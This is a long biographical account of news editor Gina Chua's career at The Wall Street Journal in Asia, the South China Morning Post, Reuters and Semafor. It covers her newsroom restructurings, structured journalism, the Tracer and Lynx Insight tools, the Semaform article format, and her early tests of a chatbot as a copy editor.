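# The career of the news editor Gina Chua

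## The Wall Street Journal in Asia and the South China Morning Post, 1993 to 2011

Gina Chua is a Singapore-born journalist who has spent most of her career running newsrooms. She directs the Tow-Knight Center for Journalism Futures at the City University of New York's journalism school. The center works on AI-intermediated news, which an AI system selects, combines or rewrites before it reaches people. According to her newsletter, (Re)Structured News, she also remains executive editor at large of Semafor, a news company that Justin Smith and Ben Smith started in 2022. Sources from before 2021 carry her earlier byline, Reg or Reginald Chua.

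The meanings of Chua's job titles vary between newsrooms. An editor-in-chief has final responsibility for everything a news organisation publishes. A managing editor usually runs the daily work under the editor-in-chief, though at some American papers the managing editor is the most senior news editor. Deputy and assistant managing editors rank below the managing editor. "Executive editor" varies most in meaning. Chua held that title at Reuters, a news agency (a company that sells its reports to other media and to businesses), where she ran operations, budgets and tools under the editor-in-chief.

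Chua studied mathematics at the University of Chicago and earned a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University. She began her career in Singapore, working in radio and television at what was then the Singapore Broadcasting Corporation, where she learned to splice reel-to-reel tape and, by her own account, "embarrassingly anchored a few TV shows". She also covered the Philippines for The Straits Times, a Singapore daily, according to a biography in the Society of Publishers in Asia's listing *Subcommittee Members*. She first worked at Reuters in the late 1980s, where she saw how fast information moves through the financial system and how much a single news item can affect it.

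### Sixteen years at The Wall Street Journal

Chua joined the Journal in 1993 as its Manila correspondent and opened its Hanoi bureau in 1995. In August 1997 she became editor of its Asian edition, then called The Asian Wall Street Journal, which the Journal's owner, Dow Jones, published from Hong Kong. Her first big story in the job was the Asian financial crisis, which had begun the month before when Thailand let its currency fall. She stayed eight years, longer than any previous editor of the edition.

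When the South China Morning Post (2009) announced her next job, it credited her with award-winning coverage of that crisis, China's economic development, terrorism in the region, the SARS epidemic and the aftermath of the 2004 tsunami. The Society's biography also lists a Pulitzer Prize and an Overseas Press Club award for members of her staff. Both institutions were writing about their own people, and it is hard to tell from these texts how much credit belongs to her and how much to her reporters.

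Dow Jones spent much of this period cutting costs in Asia, though Time's *Hong Kong Gets a Tabloid* briefly mentions a colourful redesign of the Asian Journal around 2000. In November 2001, after a sharp fall in advertising revenue, the company moved to merge the paper's news operations with those of the Far Eastern Economic Review, its Hong Kong weekly. The merger eliminated 36 editorial jobs, about a quarter of the newsroom staff, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The next year Campaign Asia (2002), a marketing and media trade magazine, reported that Chua would answer to John Bussey, a deputy managing editor of the Journal who now oversaw both Asian titles. In 2004 Dow Jones gave up the weekly Review and laid off 80 people. It promised to put the savings into the Asian Journal, AsiaNews (2004) reported.

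On 17 October 2005 the Asian edition shrank from a broadsheet to a compact, or tabloid-sized, paper, the change that readers noticed most. Chua told readers in an open letter that the smaller pages would make the paper easier to navigate. Dow Jones was changing the European edition at the same time, and it also hoped that the new format and related economies would save $17 million a year, according to The Independent's *'Wall Street Journal' to adopt compact size*. Agence France-Presse's *Asia's new-look Wall Street Journal hits the streets* (2005) described a paper with fewer and much shorter stories, more photographs and fewer of the Journal's etched drawings. Some production and editorial staff had lost their jobs, and other posts had moved to New York.

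Tim Hamlett, who taught journalism at Hong Kong Baptist University, told AFP that the paper looked better but "still looks like it is stuck in another century". He also doubted that the smaller format was more convenient, since Journal readers presumably have desks big enough for a broadsheet. Five months later, Dow Jones's chief executive, Richard Zannino, said the company would "retool" both overseas editions because some readers felt they were getting less of a paper, according to Reuters' *Wall Street Journal to 'retool' its tabloid editions* (2006). Zannino expected the complaints to fade as readers got used to the size. Dow Jones changed the format on two continents at once, so the reception is a poor guide to Chua's judgement as an editor.

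Chua had moved to New York in 2005. Accounts of her title at the Journal differ, but she probably held two in turn. She would have been assistant managing editor for budget and administration until 2008, then deputy managing editor until she left in 2009. She managed the global newsroom budget, supervised the graphics team and worked on the paper's capacity for computer-assisted reporting, the older form of data journalism, in which reporters analyse data sets to find or tell stories. According to the Post's announcement, she led the work on computer-assisted reporting. In her own later biography, she writes that she helped to develop it.

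### Editor-in-chief in Hong Kong

The South China Morning Post, an English-language Hong Kong daily first published in 1903, announced on 2 July 2009 that Chua would be its editor-in-chief. Her predecessor, C.K. Lau, had resigned to pursue what the company called personal interests. The Malaysian tycoon Robert Kuok controlled the Post's listed parent company, SCMP Group, and his daughter Kuok Hui Kwong ran it as managing director and chief executive.

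In a staff memo reproduced in the blog post *New Editor-in-chief for The South China Morning Post* (2009), Kuok Hui Kwong wrote that Chua would manage daily editorial operations and work with Kuok on long-term strategy for the coverage. Chua said she aimed to cover China's rise, build closer ties with readers in Hong Kong and find new readers anywhere who were interested in China.

David Lague started as managing editor on the same day, 13 July, and took charge of standards, training and special projects. He had reported from Beijing for the International Herald Tribune and The New York Times. The paper's two existing deputies, Wang Xiangwei and Cliff Buddle, also reported to Chua.

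She arrived at a company in trouble, which had asked staff to take voluntary pay cuts in March 2009. Its revenue fell 29 per cent that year. Display advertising fell 32 per cent, according to SCMP Group (2010).

In December she told about 40 students at the University of Hong Kong's Journalism and Media Studies Centre (JMSC) that the business that paid for journalism was "falling apart very quickly", according to JMSC's *Surviving the Media "Earthquake"* (2009). She recalled a consultant who had come to evaluate the Journal early in her time there. When Chua remarked that she was lucky to be in the news business, since people want news, the consultant replied that she was in the eyeball business, because the paper made its money by selling readers' attention to advertisers. Online publishers, who needed no printing press, had since undercut that business by offering free content.

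Chua compared the task facing newsrooms to the one facing nineteenth-century factories when electricity arrived. Electric motors freed factory owners from layouts largely dictated by the steam engine, but the owners needed time to work out better ones. Newsrooms were only beginning to rearrange their own factory floor, she said, "and we frankly don't know how to do it". She expected that talented journalists would always find work, but that mediocre journalists and middlemen would lose out. She counted senior editors like herself among the middlemen.

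On 29 December the Post laid off more than 30 editorial staff. AFP's *Hong Kong's SCMP cuts more than 30 editorial jobs* (2009) quotes the email in which Chua explained the plan. The company wanted to separate the reporting teams from the paper's production and, over time, extend their work to new online and print products. Some staff would move to other jobs and others would lose theirs, which she called "unfortunately necessary". Company insiders told AFP that the cuts affected many editorial divisions, including the Bangkok team.

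Newspaper production means fitting copy to the space, writing headlines and laying out pages. If the same team reports the news and fills the pages, the printed page tends to determine the length, deadline and form of every story. In theory, a reporting team separate from production can supply a website or a supplement just as easily. This is similar to the ideas about reusable reporting that Chua began to publish on a blog in 2010 under the name structured journalism. The company's finances were a more straightforward reason for the layoffs, and the email does not make clear to what extent the new design required them or only influenced how they were carried out.

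On 14 January 2010 the Post laid off its award-winning multimedia team, Berthelsen (2010) reported in *More Cuts at Hong Kong's Premier Paper* for the news site Asia Sentinel. The team had four people, three of whom were to leave, according to Campaign Asia's *SCMP dissembles its multimedia department*. According to an internal document, the team had 800,000 viewers a month in August 2009, up from 200,000 that January, and its revenue for the year was 54 per cent above expectations.

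The company's marketing director, Michael McComb, said that the remaining editorial staff would take over the work and continue to serve both a news audience and advertisers. According to the internal document, however, the Post would stop making editorial videos and produce only what advertisers paid for. Campaign Asia did not report who made the decision. The newsroom was closing its video operation just after promising its staff new online products, even though the operation's audience had quadrupled in seven months.

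### What the newsroom did in 2010

Chua returned to the university on 30 September 2010 to give a talk she called "The Alchemy of Information", part of a series with media employers. According to the advance notice, JMSC's *Sept 30* (2010), she would answer questions including who would pay the bills and what journalism was for once anyone could publish. An item that JMSC (2011) posted under the same title the following February is probably a recording of the talk.

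Chua said journalists had always worked like alchemists, taking base information, adding analysis and narrative, and hoping for gold. Now they had to learn to live with "the science, the chemistry and the audience". In JMSC's *SCMP's Top Editor Talks About Changing Technologies, Changing Times, Changing Newsrooms* (2010), she called it a golden age for tools, collaboration and ease of publishing, but also a worrying time for journalists, because advertising revenue was hard to find as readers went online. The Post charged for its website. She thought journalism had to keep witnessing events, acting as a watchdog, and explaining and analysing the world. She described building a sense of community as something it did "in the old days".

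That year the Post hired its first social media editor, Yolanda Ma, and added analysis in print and online, particularly on China, the environment, health and business. In its annual report for 2010, SCMP Group (2011) listed the reporting it was proudest of. The Post had revealed that Li Peng, the former Chinese premier, had written diaries about the days before the Tiananmen crackdown, and that they were due to be published. Its reporters had gone through hundreds of old land leases to find the favourable terms on which Hong Kong's exclusive clubs held prime sites. They had also broken the news of a development near an unspoilt beach, and the developers scaled it back after the story appeared.

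The Post launched its iPad edition on 23 July 2010, the day the device went on sale in Hong Kong, as a free trial version with limited content. In late November it launched CitizenMap, an online map on which readers could report illegal dumping and other environmental damage for the Post's journalists to check and follow up. The map drew about three reports a day. CitizenMap seems to closely reflect Chua's interests, since it gathered facts in an organised form that reporters could return to. However, the company credited both products to its digital business team. In its announcement *SCMP announces two senior appointments*, it singled out Etienne Maccario, a manager on the digital side, for a "pivotal role" in the iPad launch and in the tools for collecting readers' reports.

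The annual report also thanked Chua by name for leading an editorial team that had won a record 60 awards in the year. However, at least 22 of those awards were for work done in 2009, and she had been in charge for less than half of that year. Circulation is a more reliable measure. The daily paper's average circulation rose from 100,860 in the first half of 2009 to 101,801 in the first half of 2010, and the Sunday edition's rose from 75,896 to 79,038. These gains were small, but the paper made them after losing more than 30 editorial staff, at a time when many newspapers were losing readers to free news online.

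SCMP Group's operating profit from its principal activities fell 80 per cent in 2009, from HK$227.6 million to HK$45.6 million. When Chua left, AFP wrote that the Post had largely escaped the industry's decline and cited an operating profit of HK$185.2 million for 2009, but HK$134.9 million of that was a paper gain from revaluing investment properties, according to the group's *Final Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2009*.

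The real recovery came in 2010, when the same measure rose to HK$158 million. In its results release, SCMP Group (2011) attributed the improvement to cost control, new business and healthier markets for advertising, recruitment and share listings. An editor controls few of those things. Chua would have contributed through the savings from the restructuring and any journalism that helped keep readers, but the accounts do not isolate either effect.

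### The departure

On 4 March 2011 Kuok Hui Kwong told staff by email that Chua would resign at the end of the month. She called Chua "a valued leader of the editorial team" and gave no reason. Li (2011) reported in *SCMP editor-in-chief Reginald Chua to depart end of March* that Buddle, who had been at the paper for 16 years, would become acting editor-in-chief. Chua had held the post for 20 months. According to AFP's *Chief of H.K.'s South China Morning Post quits* (2011), she was the seventh editor since 2000.

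The reasons for Chua's departure are less well documented. Asia Sentinel's *The South China Morning Post's Revolving Door Revolves Again* reported a rumour, still unconfirmed, that the Kuok family had forced her out. The fuller text in Malaysiakini's *SCMP editor leaves as Star's influence increases* cites unspecified reports in Hong Kong and Malaysia that Robert Kuok was unhappy with critical reporting about China. It also describes a struggle with Steven Tan, an executive hired about a year earlier from The Star, a Malaysian daily owned by a political party. Sources inside the paper said that Chua had lost "a couple of key battles" with Tan, including one over a very expensive redesign that she opposed.

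AFP relayed a similar Financial Times report of a falling-out between Chua and Tan. Jonathan Fenby, a former editor of the Post, told the Financial Times that sensitive stories may also have caused tension, because people saw Chua as pushing for harder-hitting coverage of the mainland.

The quarrel with Tan is the best supported of these explanations, since two news organisations reported it, though they may have heard it from the same people. A later release from the South China Morning Post confirms the print redesign, which came out in May 2011, two months after Chua left. Asia Sentinel placed Tan above Chua, but the Post's notice of its two senior appointments, from around the turn of 2011, listed Chua as still reporting directly to Kuok Hui Kwong, though a formal reporting line is weak evidence of who had more influence.

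There is less evidence that she lost the job because of China coverage. Fenby offered this only as a possibility, and in its annual report, published after she left, the company boasted of the Li Peng story and the paper's coverage of the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. That counts against the theory, though annual reports are written for shareholders and may not show what an owner thinks in private. A short tenure at this newspaper also needs no special explanation. According to Asia Sentinel, three of her predecessors had short tenures too: Robert Keatley and Thomas Abraham lasted two years each, and Mark Clifford only one.

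Chua did not give her side at the time. AFP's calls to her office went unanswered, and Asia Sentinel could not reach her. The biography on her newsletter lists the dates of the job and her responsibilities but leaves out the reasons.

Other senior staff left after Chua. Lague resigned in June 2011, telling the company that the two years had been "rewarding" but it was time to move on. Campaign Asia's *SCMP managing editor David Lague resigns* said he and Chua had come to the paper as a "package". The editor of the Post's magazine left at the same time, and when the culture editor, Janelle Carrigan, resigned in July, Campaign Asia's *Janelle Carrigan, culture editor of SCMP resigns after 16 months* reported four senior departures in a few months. The company eventually gave the top job to Wang Xiangwei, one of the two deputies Chua had inherited. By then Chua had returned to Reuters, this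 time in New York.

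## Data editor and executive editor at Reuters, 2011 to 2022

Chua joined Thomson Reuters as its data editor in New York in 2011, soon after leaving Hong Kong. The company owns the Reuters news agency and sells databases to lawyers, accountants and financial professionals. Chua thought its journalists made too little use of those databases. In a 2011 interview, *Can lessons from Thomson Reuters’ data business help transform its journalism?*, she told Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the news industry, that her job was getting Reuters "to use data more effectively in journalism".

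She also wanted to change what reporters did with the facts they gathered themselves. Her blog was about this idea, called structured journalism, and Reuters gave her a large newsroom in which to try it.

### Structured journalism

A reporter who covers a murder comes back with far more than the story needs: ages, addresses, times, court dates, the names of witnesses. The article uses what fits, and the rest stays in a notebook. In CJR's *Connecting China, visually* (2013), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, Chua estimated that a story captures only 10 to 20 per cent of what its writer reported. Even the facts that reach print are hard to use again. The software of the time could search an article for a word, but it could not reliably pull the facts out of the sentences. (Generative AI has since made some parts of her method unnecessary, as she acknowledges in (Re)Structured News.)

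Structured journalism instead keeps facts as records, which are entries in a database. Records of the same kind share the same fields, or labelled slots. Chua's example was PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that a Florida newspaper, now the Tampa Bay Times, launched in 2007. Newspapers had long run "truth squad" stories, in which a reporter checks a campaign commercial or a speech. Waite (2007), who built the site, explained that PolitiFact broke such stories into parts because every political statement has the same basic pieces, starting with a speaker. Other fields include the subject and the ruling, the worst of which is "Pants on Fire".

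If a senator makes a false claim about taxes, the fact-checker still writes an explanation that reads as a short article, but also fills in the fields. The site can then show the claim on the senator's page, add it to the senator's tally of false statements and list it with other claims about taxes. If the senator makes another claim a month later, one new record updates all those pages. Someone would have to rewrite a newspaper article about the senator's honesty to bring it up to date.

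Chua named the approach, but Adrian Holovaty, a journalist and web developer, had already made the case for it in 2006 in *A fundamental way newspaper sites need to change*. A page at CUNY's journalism school quotes his complaint that newspapers boil information down into "a big blob of text" that nobody can repurpose. Waite credits the essay with inspiring PolitiFact. Chua applied the idea to the daily work of whole newsrooms and made an economic argument for it.

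In *Same Old, Same Old* (2014), which she posted on her blog as structureofnews, Chua discussed a survey in which most publishers got less than 10 per cent of their traffic from stories more than three days old. A newsroom that can build new pages from facts it has already collected spreads the cost of the reporting over more time and more readers. In another 2014 post, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted as *Changing The Times*, she argued that the best subjects might be those that need constant updating, because rivals with fewer reporters could not keep up.

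That post also gave an example of what happens without structure. According to a leaked internal report, The New York Times spent 15 years struggling to build a useful recipe database because nobody had tagged the recipes by ingredient and cooking time. The paper eventually had to go back and tag them, at great cost.

The main difficulty is that newsrooms must do the work before they see any saving. Someone has to choose the fields before knowing what questions people will ask. Homicide Watch, a site that tracked every murder in Washington, recorded race and age but not income, so nobody could use its database to study income. Reporters then have to fill in the fields every day, accurately and in consistent terms, on top of writing their stories. In GIJN's *The Scarecrow and the Watchdog*, Chua called newsroom culture "a huge obstacle" to this, since most reporters see their output as a story.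 She conceded that investing in databases took "a leap of faith" that many newspapers would not make.

In February 2014, Chua met the creators of PolitiFact and Homicide Watch in New York to discuss why so few newsrooms had followed their example. *Creating new forms of journalism that put readers in charge* (Adair, 2014) lists some of the group's explanations: inflexible publishing software, business managers used to selling the old product, and editors busy with layoffs.

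Structured stories may also be less engaging to read. Chua told Chava Gourarie, who wrote about the movement for CJR in 2015, that their narrative "is not as exciting". The Boston Globe had used the method to cover the trial of one of the Boston Marathon bombers, with a network linking witnesses and evidence. One of its editors later doubted that the upkeep had been the best use of resources. The method seems to suit subjects in which the same kind of event recurs, such as murders or campaign claims. Even there, it did not guarantee financial survival. The original Homicide Watch closed in 2015, as did Circa, a news app that split stories into small units and updated them. Both were small operations, though, and Chua's argument was mainly about large newsrooms that already employed the reporters.

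### Connected China

Connected China was Chua's main attempt at Reuters to prove the argument. It was a database of China's elite, mostly its political leaders, with a website designed for the iPad. She had overseen a similar project at the South China Morning Post, an interactive database of relationships among Hong Kong's elite, according to the Online News Association's profile *Gina Chua* (2021).

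Research began in August 2011, within months of her arrival, and the site opened on 28 February 2013. A small team of bilingual reporters in Hong Kong, many of them recent graduates, worked through government websites, policy papers, Chinese and English news reports and academic texts. Nieman Lab's *Reuters bets big on context, structure and dataviz to understand power* (2013) reports that they chose a fixed set of terms, such as "mentor", "protege" and "chief of staff", and recorded each link between two people under one of them. The database held thousands of people and institutions, 30,000 connections and a quarter of a million words of text, according to *Reconnecting China*, a retrospective by Fathom, the Boston firm that designed the site.

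A user could tap on a leader such as Jiang Zemin, the former president, and see his family, allies and protégés spread out around him, then the people connected to them. Other views showed which institutions controlled which and compared officials' careers step by step. Fathom promised in its launch announcement, *Connected China*, that users would see who was likely to hold power in 10 to 20 years as well as who held it now. The designers had put an introductory section called China 101 off to one side, but every tester tapped it first, so the designers reworked it and moved it to the front.

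Accounts differ on how much of this was Chua's own work. The Online News Association credits her with creating the project, and CJR called her its chief editor. The site's credits, which its designers have archived as Reuters' *Connected China* (2013), name Irene Jay Liu as editor and project leader. They also list Yolanda Ma, the Post's first social media editor under Chua, as one of two production heads. A later biography, the Pulitzer Center's *Gina Chua*, says that Chua "oversaw the creation" of the app, which fits the evidence best. She provided the approach and the backing, Liu's team built the database, and Fathom built what users saw.

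Reviewers admired the app's design but were less sure it was useful. The South China Morning Post's *Reuters' China power map is totally awesome and somewhat informative* found the biographies sparse and asked whether the app had been worth a year of Reuters' time. Nieman Lab pointed out that returning users could not easily tell what had changed, because the site always opened on the same page.

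China blocked the site by the morning after its launch. Chua had planned for Reuters' roughly 100 staff in China to keep adding what they learned, so the database would grow with the daily reporting. She admitted to Nieman Lab that this was "a hard thing to try and sell in a newsroom", and it did not happen. Fathom wrote in 2018 that Thomson Reuters had shelved the project soon after launch and that the data dated from 2013.

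The designers also noted that the five men who joined China's top leadership body in 2017 all appeared in the app as "Rising Stars". That is impressive, but hard to judge without knowing how many other officials had the same label. The project showed that a news agency could turn its knowledge of a country into a database, but it did not test Chua's economic argument, which depended on years of reuse. In *Changing The Times*, she wrote that Reuters had planned Connected China as a platform for similar databases, but that she knew "from hard-won experience" that this was easier said than done.

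### Tracer

After Connected China, which stored what reporters already knew, Reuters' next large project under Chua was News Tracer, a tool that searched Twitter for events they had not heard about yet. Reuters first discussed it publicly in November 2016, after about two years of development. In Nieman Lab's *Reuters built its own algorithmic prediction tool to help it spot* (2016), Chua said News Tracer had come out of "an existential question for the news agency". Reuters' business depended heavily on being first, but witnesses with smartphones were often posting before any reporter arrived.

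*Is it news or noise?*, part of Thomson Reuters' annual report for 2016, presents Tracer as a joint project of Chua and Sameena Shah, a research director. Shah's researchers designed the algorithms. The first main paper, *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016), has 15 authors, but neither it nor its successor lists Chua as one. Her biographies say that she "drove" Tracer's development, which probably means that she made the case for it and told the researchers what the newsroom needed.

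*Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017), the second paper, describes the system in detail. Tracer took in about 12 million tweets a day, or about 2 per cent of the total. Half were a random sample, and the rest came from 4,993 accounts and 376 keywords that Reuters journalists had chosen. Filters then removed spam, advertising and chit-chat. The researchers tuned them to keep doubtful tweets, because losing a story was worse than letting some noise through. The filters discarded 78 per cent of the tweets they received, but wrongly removed less than 1 per cent of those worth keeping.

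The software then looked for tweets with similar content. Three were enough to form a cluster, and if the cluster did not match an existing one, Tracer treated it as a new event. For a headline, it picked a typical tweet from the cluster that had no slang or first-person language.

Each event's newsworthiness score combined three measures. The first two compared its topics and the names in it with a year of tweets from 31 news organisations' accounts. The third measured public attention by dividing the logarithm of the number of tweets in the cluster by the logarithm of 500. A cluster of three tweets scored about 0.18, one of 22 scored about 0.5, and any above 500 scored 1. The first few dozen tweets therefore raised the score much more than the next few hundred, which suited a tool for spotting events early.

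Tracer gave each event a separate score, from -1 to 1, for how likely it was to be true. For a new cluster, it followed the claim back to its earliest source and assessed that source, so a story from a satirical site would score badly. As the cluster grew, it also weighed people's reactions, such as "this is a hoax" or "just confirmed". Journalists saw the result as a row of five dots, with green for probably true, yellow for suspicious and red for probably false.

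In one week of August 2017, Tracer found an average of 16,261 events a day and marked 6,695 as possibly newsworthy. Reuters journalists sent about 3,360 internal alerts a day and published around 255 stories. In an earlier test, Tracer had found about 70 per cent of the headlines that Reuters, the Associated Press and CNN published in a week.

Tracer was much weaker at identifying real news than its coverage suggested. In a sample of 400 events that the researchers checked, about two thirds of those it labelled as news were news, and it missed about 40 per cent of the real news events. It did worse before any news agency had reported an event, when journalists needed it most.

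Liu and colleagues reported that more than 95 per cent of the events Tracer's truth score rated as true were true, even when a cluster had only three tweets. But 99 per cent of the newsworthy events in their sample were true, so the score added almost nothing for those. It was more useful for rumours, since a little over 60 per cent of the ones Tracer flagged were false. Tracer flagged only about 65 to 75 per cent of the clusters about the best-known fake stories of the 2016 American election. Accounts that Twitter had verified sometimes spread those stories too, which made the source a poor guide to whether a story was true.

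Tracer's main strength was speed. The researchers compared it with six large news organisations on 66 prominent stories and found that it led by an average of 27 minutes on unexpected events. It fell behind on expected ones, such as election results, which reporters were already watching. However, these figures compare unconfirmed tips with published reports, which take time to check. In the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, a witness's tweet set off a Tracer cluster at 1.22 a.m. An automated disaster feed that the company had developed for financial clients reported the shooting at 1.39, after the truth score had risen, and Reuters issued its own alert at 1.49. According to Thomson Reuters, journalists in the newsroom always verified the information themselves before publishing.

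Chua was still presenting Tracer at a conference on 7 November, probably in 2018, according to *How Reuters uses robots to analyse data*. The Pulitzer Center's biography of her, written after she left Reuters, describes Tracer in the past tense. It is unclear when Reuters stopped using it.

### Lynx Insight and the "cybernetic newsroom"

On 12 March 2018 Reuters launched Lynx Insight, which searched the company's financial data for facts that might make a story. Padraic Cassidy, Reuters' editor for news technology, told the trade site Journalism.co.uk that the team had started by asking journalists which questions they most wanted answered and which repetitive tasks a machine could take over. The developers then wrote sentence templates with gaps for the figures. *New automated tool at Reuters helps its 'cybernetic newsrooms' find stories* quotes an example sentence giving the rise in Johnson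 & Johnson's share price, the new price and the time. Reporters could share the templates and adjust them for their own beats.

Chua announced the tool in a blog post that said Reuters was building a "cybernetic newsroom". Machines would search large amounts of data without tiring, while journalists would ask the questions, judge what mattered and supply the context. Roush (2018), in *Machines and humans in the Reuters newsroom*, quotes her as saying more bluntly that "machines write bad stories and journalists struggle with mounds of data".

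She compared machines and humans to cars and horses, according to *Horses and cars in Reuters cybernetic newsroom* (2018) on The Baron, a site for current and former Reuters staff. A car is better for travelling long distances at speed, but a horse is better for fording a river. She told Media Update that using each for its strengths made more sense than turning machines into "poor copies of humans".

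The division was less strict than the slogan suggests. According to Digiday's *Uh-oh, Reuters has a robot writer who can churn out earnings reports*, about two dozen journalists had tested Lynx, and it could write two thirds of a story about a company's earnings. Such stories are mostly figures in a standard order, so this is consistent with Chua's view that machines should not write in-depth articles, but it shows that the boundary depended on the kind of story. Her low opinion of machine writing also concerned the template software of 2018, before large language models came into newsrooms. There is much less evidence about how well Lynx worked than about how well Tracer did.

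### Running the newsroom

Besides working on new tools, Chua took on more responsibility for running the newsroom. By 2014 she managed newsroom operations as well as the data and graphics teams. In 2020 she was global managing editor, operations, responsible for editorial budgets, logistics, and safety and security, according to ISOJ's *Reg Chua*, a conference biography. The newsroom had about 2,300 people. During the Covid-19 pandemic she bought protective equipment for them from around the world, including thousands of N95 masks, and wrote rules for covering hospitals and public events safely, the Online News Association reported.

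Reuters made Chua executive editor in April 2021. Talking Biz News reported that the role was new and that she would report to Alessandra Galloni, the editor-in-chief. A trade headline had called her executive editor in January 2014, but her full title, as listed in the programme for ONA's conference session *From Data to Audience* that year, was "Executive Editor, Editorial Operations, Data & Innovation". The 2021 title was not limited to particular areas, although much of the work was the same. Chua kept responsibility for operations, budgets, administration, safety and security, and took on technology projects to support new forms of reporting and widen Reuters' coverage. She had transitioned in late 2020 and was one of the most senior openly transgender journalists in the industry.

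Galloni called her "instrumental" in creating the data and graphics teams, and credited her with building a safety, security and mental health system that Galloni described as industry-leading. Employers can be expected to praise someone when announcing a promotion, and there is no public data to check the safety claim against. Her role in the data and graphics teams is easier to confirm, because several accounts over the years describe her managing or helping to build them.

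She held the post for about a year. ISOJ (2022) introduced her in April 2022 as the incoming executive editor of Semafor, and she started there in May.

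## First executive editor of Semafor, from 2022

On 15 March 2022, Press Gazette's *Gina Chua joins Ben Smith and Justin B Smith* (2022) reported that Chua was leaving Reuters for a start-up that had not yet announced its name. She would be executive editor, reporting to Ben Smith, the editor-in-chief. Ben Smith had edited BuzzFeed News and written the media column at The New York Times. His co-founder, Justin Smith (no relation), had run Bloomberg Media. The two had first discussed a global news outlet at Davos in January 2018, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meet the Smiths* (2022).

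Chua joined Semafor in May 2022 "as part of the founding team", according to her CUNY biography, and Axios (2022) called her its first major editorial hire. Some accounts loosely call her a co-founder, but the Smiths had announced the company two months before she signed up.

Chua's first task was to recruit staff. In a memo quoted in The Hill's *Dave Weigel leaving Washington Post for Semafor*, Ben Smith told staff that he and Chua had started working together in May and spent the summer recruiting. Semafor had about 60 employees around its launch on 18 October, more than half of them reporters. In the last weeks before the launch, Chua, Smith and the head of video, Joe Posner, interviewed prominent journalists about the state of news. One of them, the British broadcaster Piers Morgan, said the approach "flies completely in the face of what most people are currently doing", according to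 Smith (2022), in *Welcome to Semafor*.

### The Semaform

The founders wanted to reach what Justin Smith called "two hundred million educated, English-speaking readers" around the world. They believed these readers had too much news and did not know which of it to trust. A Gallup poll published on launch day found that only 34 per cent of Americans trusted the mass media. Semafor responded by hiring well-known reporters and letting them state their views openly, linking to rivals' work, and not treating America as the centre of every story. It also changed the format of the news article.

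In *What is a Semaform, anyway?* (2022), Chua explains Semafor's new article format, the Semaform, using the format itself. Under the heading "The News", she announces that Semafor is breaking articles into five parts and lists them. Under "Gina's view", she argues that ordinary articles weave fact and analysis together so tightly that readers cannot tell them apart.

"Room for Disagreement" then presents a case against her. Journalists such as Maria Ressa, the Filipina Nobel laureate, worry more about how news spreads than about how reporters write it. Someone whose feed contains only lies will never see a Semafor story, so a better format can help only a little. "The View From" covers countries without a free press, where people's main difficulty is getting basic facts. "Notable" links to surveys by other organisations.

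Like structured journalism, the format divides a story into labelled parts. But the parts are still prose, and nobody can sort or recombine them as they could PolitiFact's records. Chua did not invent the format alone. Ben Smith had told The New York Times before the launch that he wanted to open up "the black box of the news article".

Jon Allsop reviewed the launch in *Semaform and function* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022), which he wrote as a Semaform. He found that in some of the first day's stories, the section for the reporter's view read like more reporting, and one of these sections even quoted sources. He argued that the headings would only add confusion if readers could not tell the sections apart. He also doubted that anyone could fully separate fact from analysis, because choosing a story and deciding which facts to put first already involves analysis. Chua's own article supports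 his doubt, because she writes in its "News" section that Semafor is "redesigning the atomic unit of written news", which is closer to a sales pitch than to an undisputed fact.

Allsop liked the links to other outlets and the admission that reporters have opinions. He also found that writing in the format helped him add nuance. Neither he nor Chua had evidence on whether the format made readers trust a story more.

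Semafor has since become more flexible about the headings. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article by Semafor's media editor about a disputed journalism fellowship, used "The Scoop", "Know More" and "Max's view". It had no "Room for Disagreement" and gave the two sides' arguments under "Know More".

### When two sides are not equal

Allsop also worried that "Room for Disagreement" could end up pairing every claim with an opposing one, however weak. "Joe Biden won in 2020," he wrote. "Room for disagreement?" Chua addressed the general problem in *Collier Award Issue Spotlight*, an essay for a journalism ethics prize that she helped judge. She assumed reporters agree that they should not present two positions as equals when the facts support only one, and she discussed two mistakes they make even when they accept this rule.

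One practice Chua questioned is quoting a false claim because it is vivid and then adding that it is untrue. Her examples were politicians who speak of the "genital mutilation" of trans minors or call gay people "groomers". "But why repeat falsehoods in the first place?" she asked. She argued that if the point is to show how extreme the speaker is, the story should say so and give much more context, because otherwise the most extreme voices define the debate.

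The other mistake is to accept the terms activists on either side use to frame an issue. A story can be accurate and fair within those terms and still address the wrong question. Reporters once spent a lot of time on whether climate change was real, Chua wrote, when they could have been covering its effects and what people were doing about them. In the early years of AIDS, reporters often focused on the danger the virus posed to straight Americans while it was already ravaging gay communities. She considered both stories legitimate, but only the second urgent.

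Her advice on quotations is easy to apply once the facts are settled, but her advice on framing is harder to follow because an editor has to reject the activists' question and choose a better one. That choice is also a judgement, as Allsop had said of news in general, and the climate and AIDS examples look clearer now than they did to editors at the time.

Ben Smith had a different emphasis. At a Semafor forum in September 2022, the television host Mehdi Hasan urged journalists to drop the words "both sides". Smith replied that journalists also faced pressure to deny that a second side ever existed, Scire (2022) reported for Nieman Lab. The two positions are compatible if "Room for Disagreement" challenges only the reporter's analysis, not established facts. Chua's launch-day article used it that way. It also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 76 per cent of Americans, but only 44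 per cent of journalists, said that reporters should always strive to give every side equal coverage. (Chua's article mistakenly gave the journalists' figure as 55 per cent, which was the share who disagreed.) She thought the gap helped explain the loss of trust.

### AI in a small newsroom

OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks after Semafor's launch, and by February 2023 Chua was testing chatbots as copy editors. She gave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, stories in which she had planted errors. One story called Ron DeSantis the governor of Miami, and another said that falling birth rates would increase China's population. She wrote in Semafor's *How chatbots can change journalism. Or not* that Claude corrected the mistakes, smoothed the prose and explained its changes. She called the result "acceptable, middling, competent copy editing", which in her view described 80 per cent of the copy editing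 in most newsrooms. She thought a chatbot could do the first edit under supervision, particularly where staff were writing in a second language.

She also had Claude rewrite a story about China's birth rate in the styles of four news organisations. The Fox News version had the headline "China Demographic Crisis: Is Communism to Blame?" She saw nothing inherently wrong with tailoring stories to different readers, since she had routinely done so by hand at The Asian Wall Street Journal.

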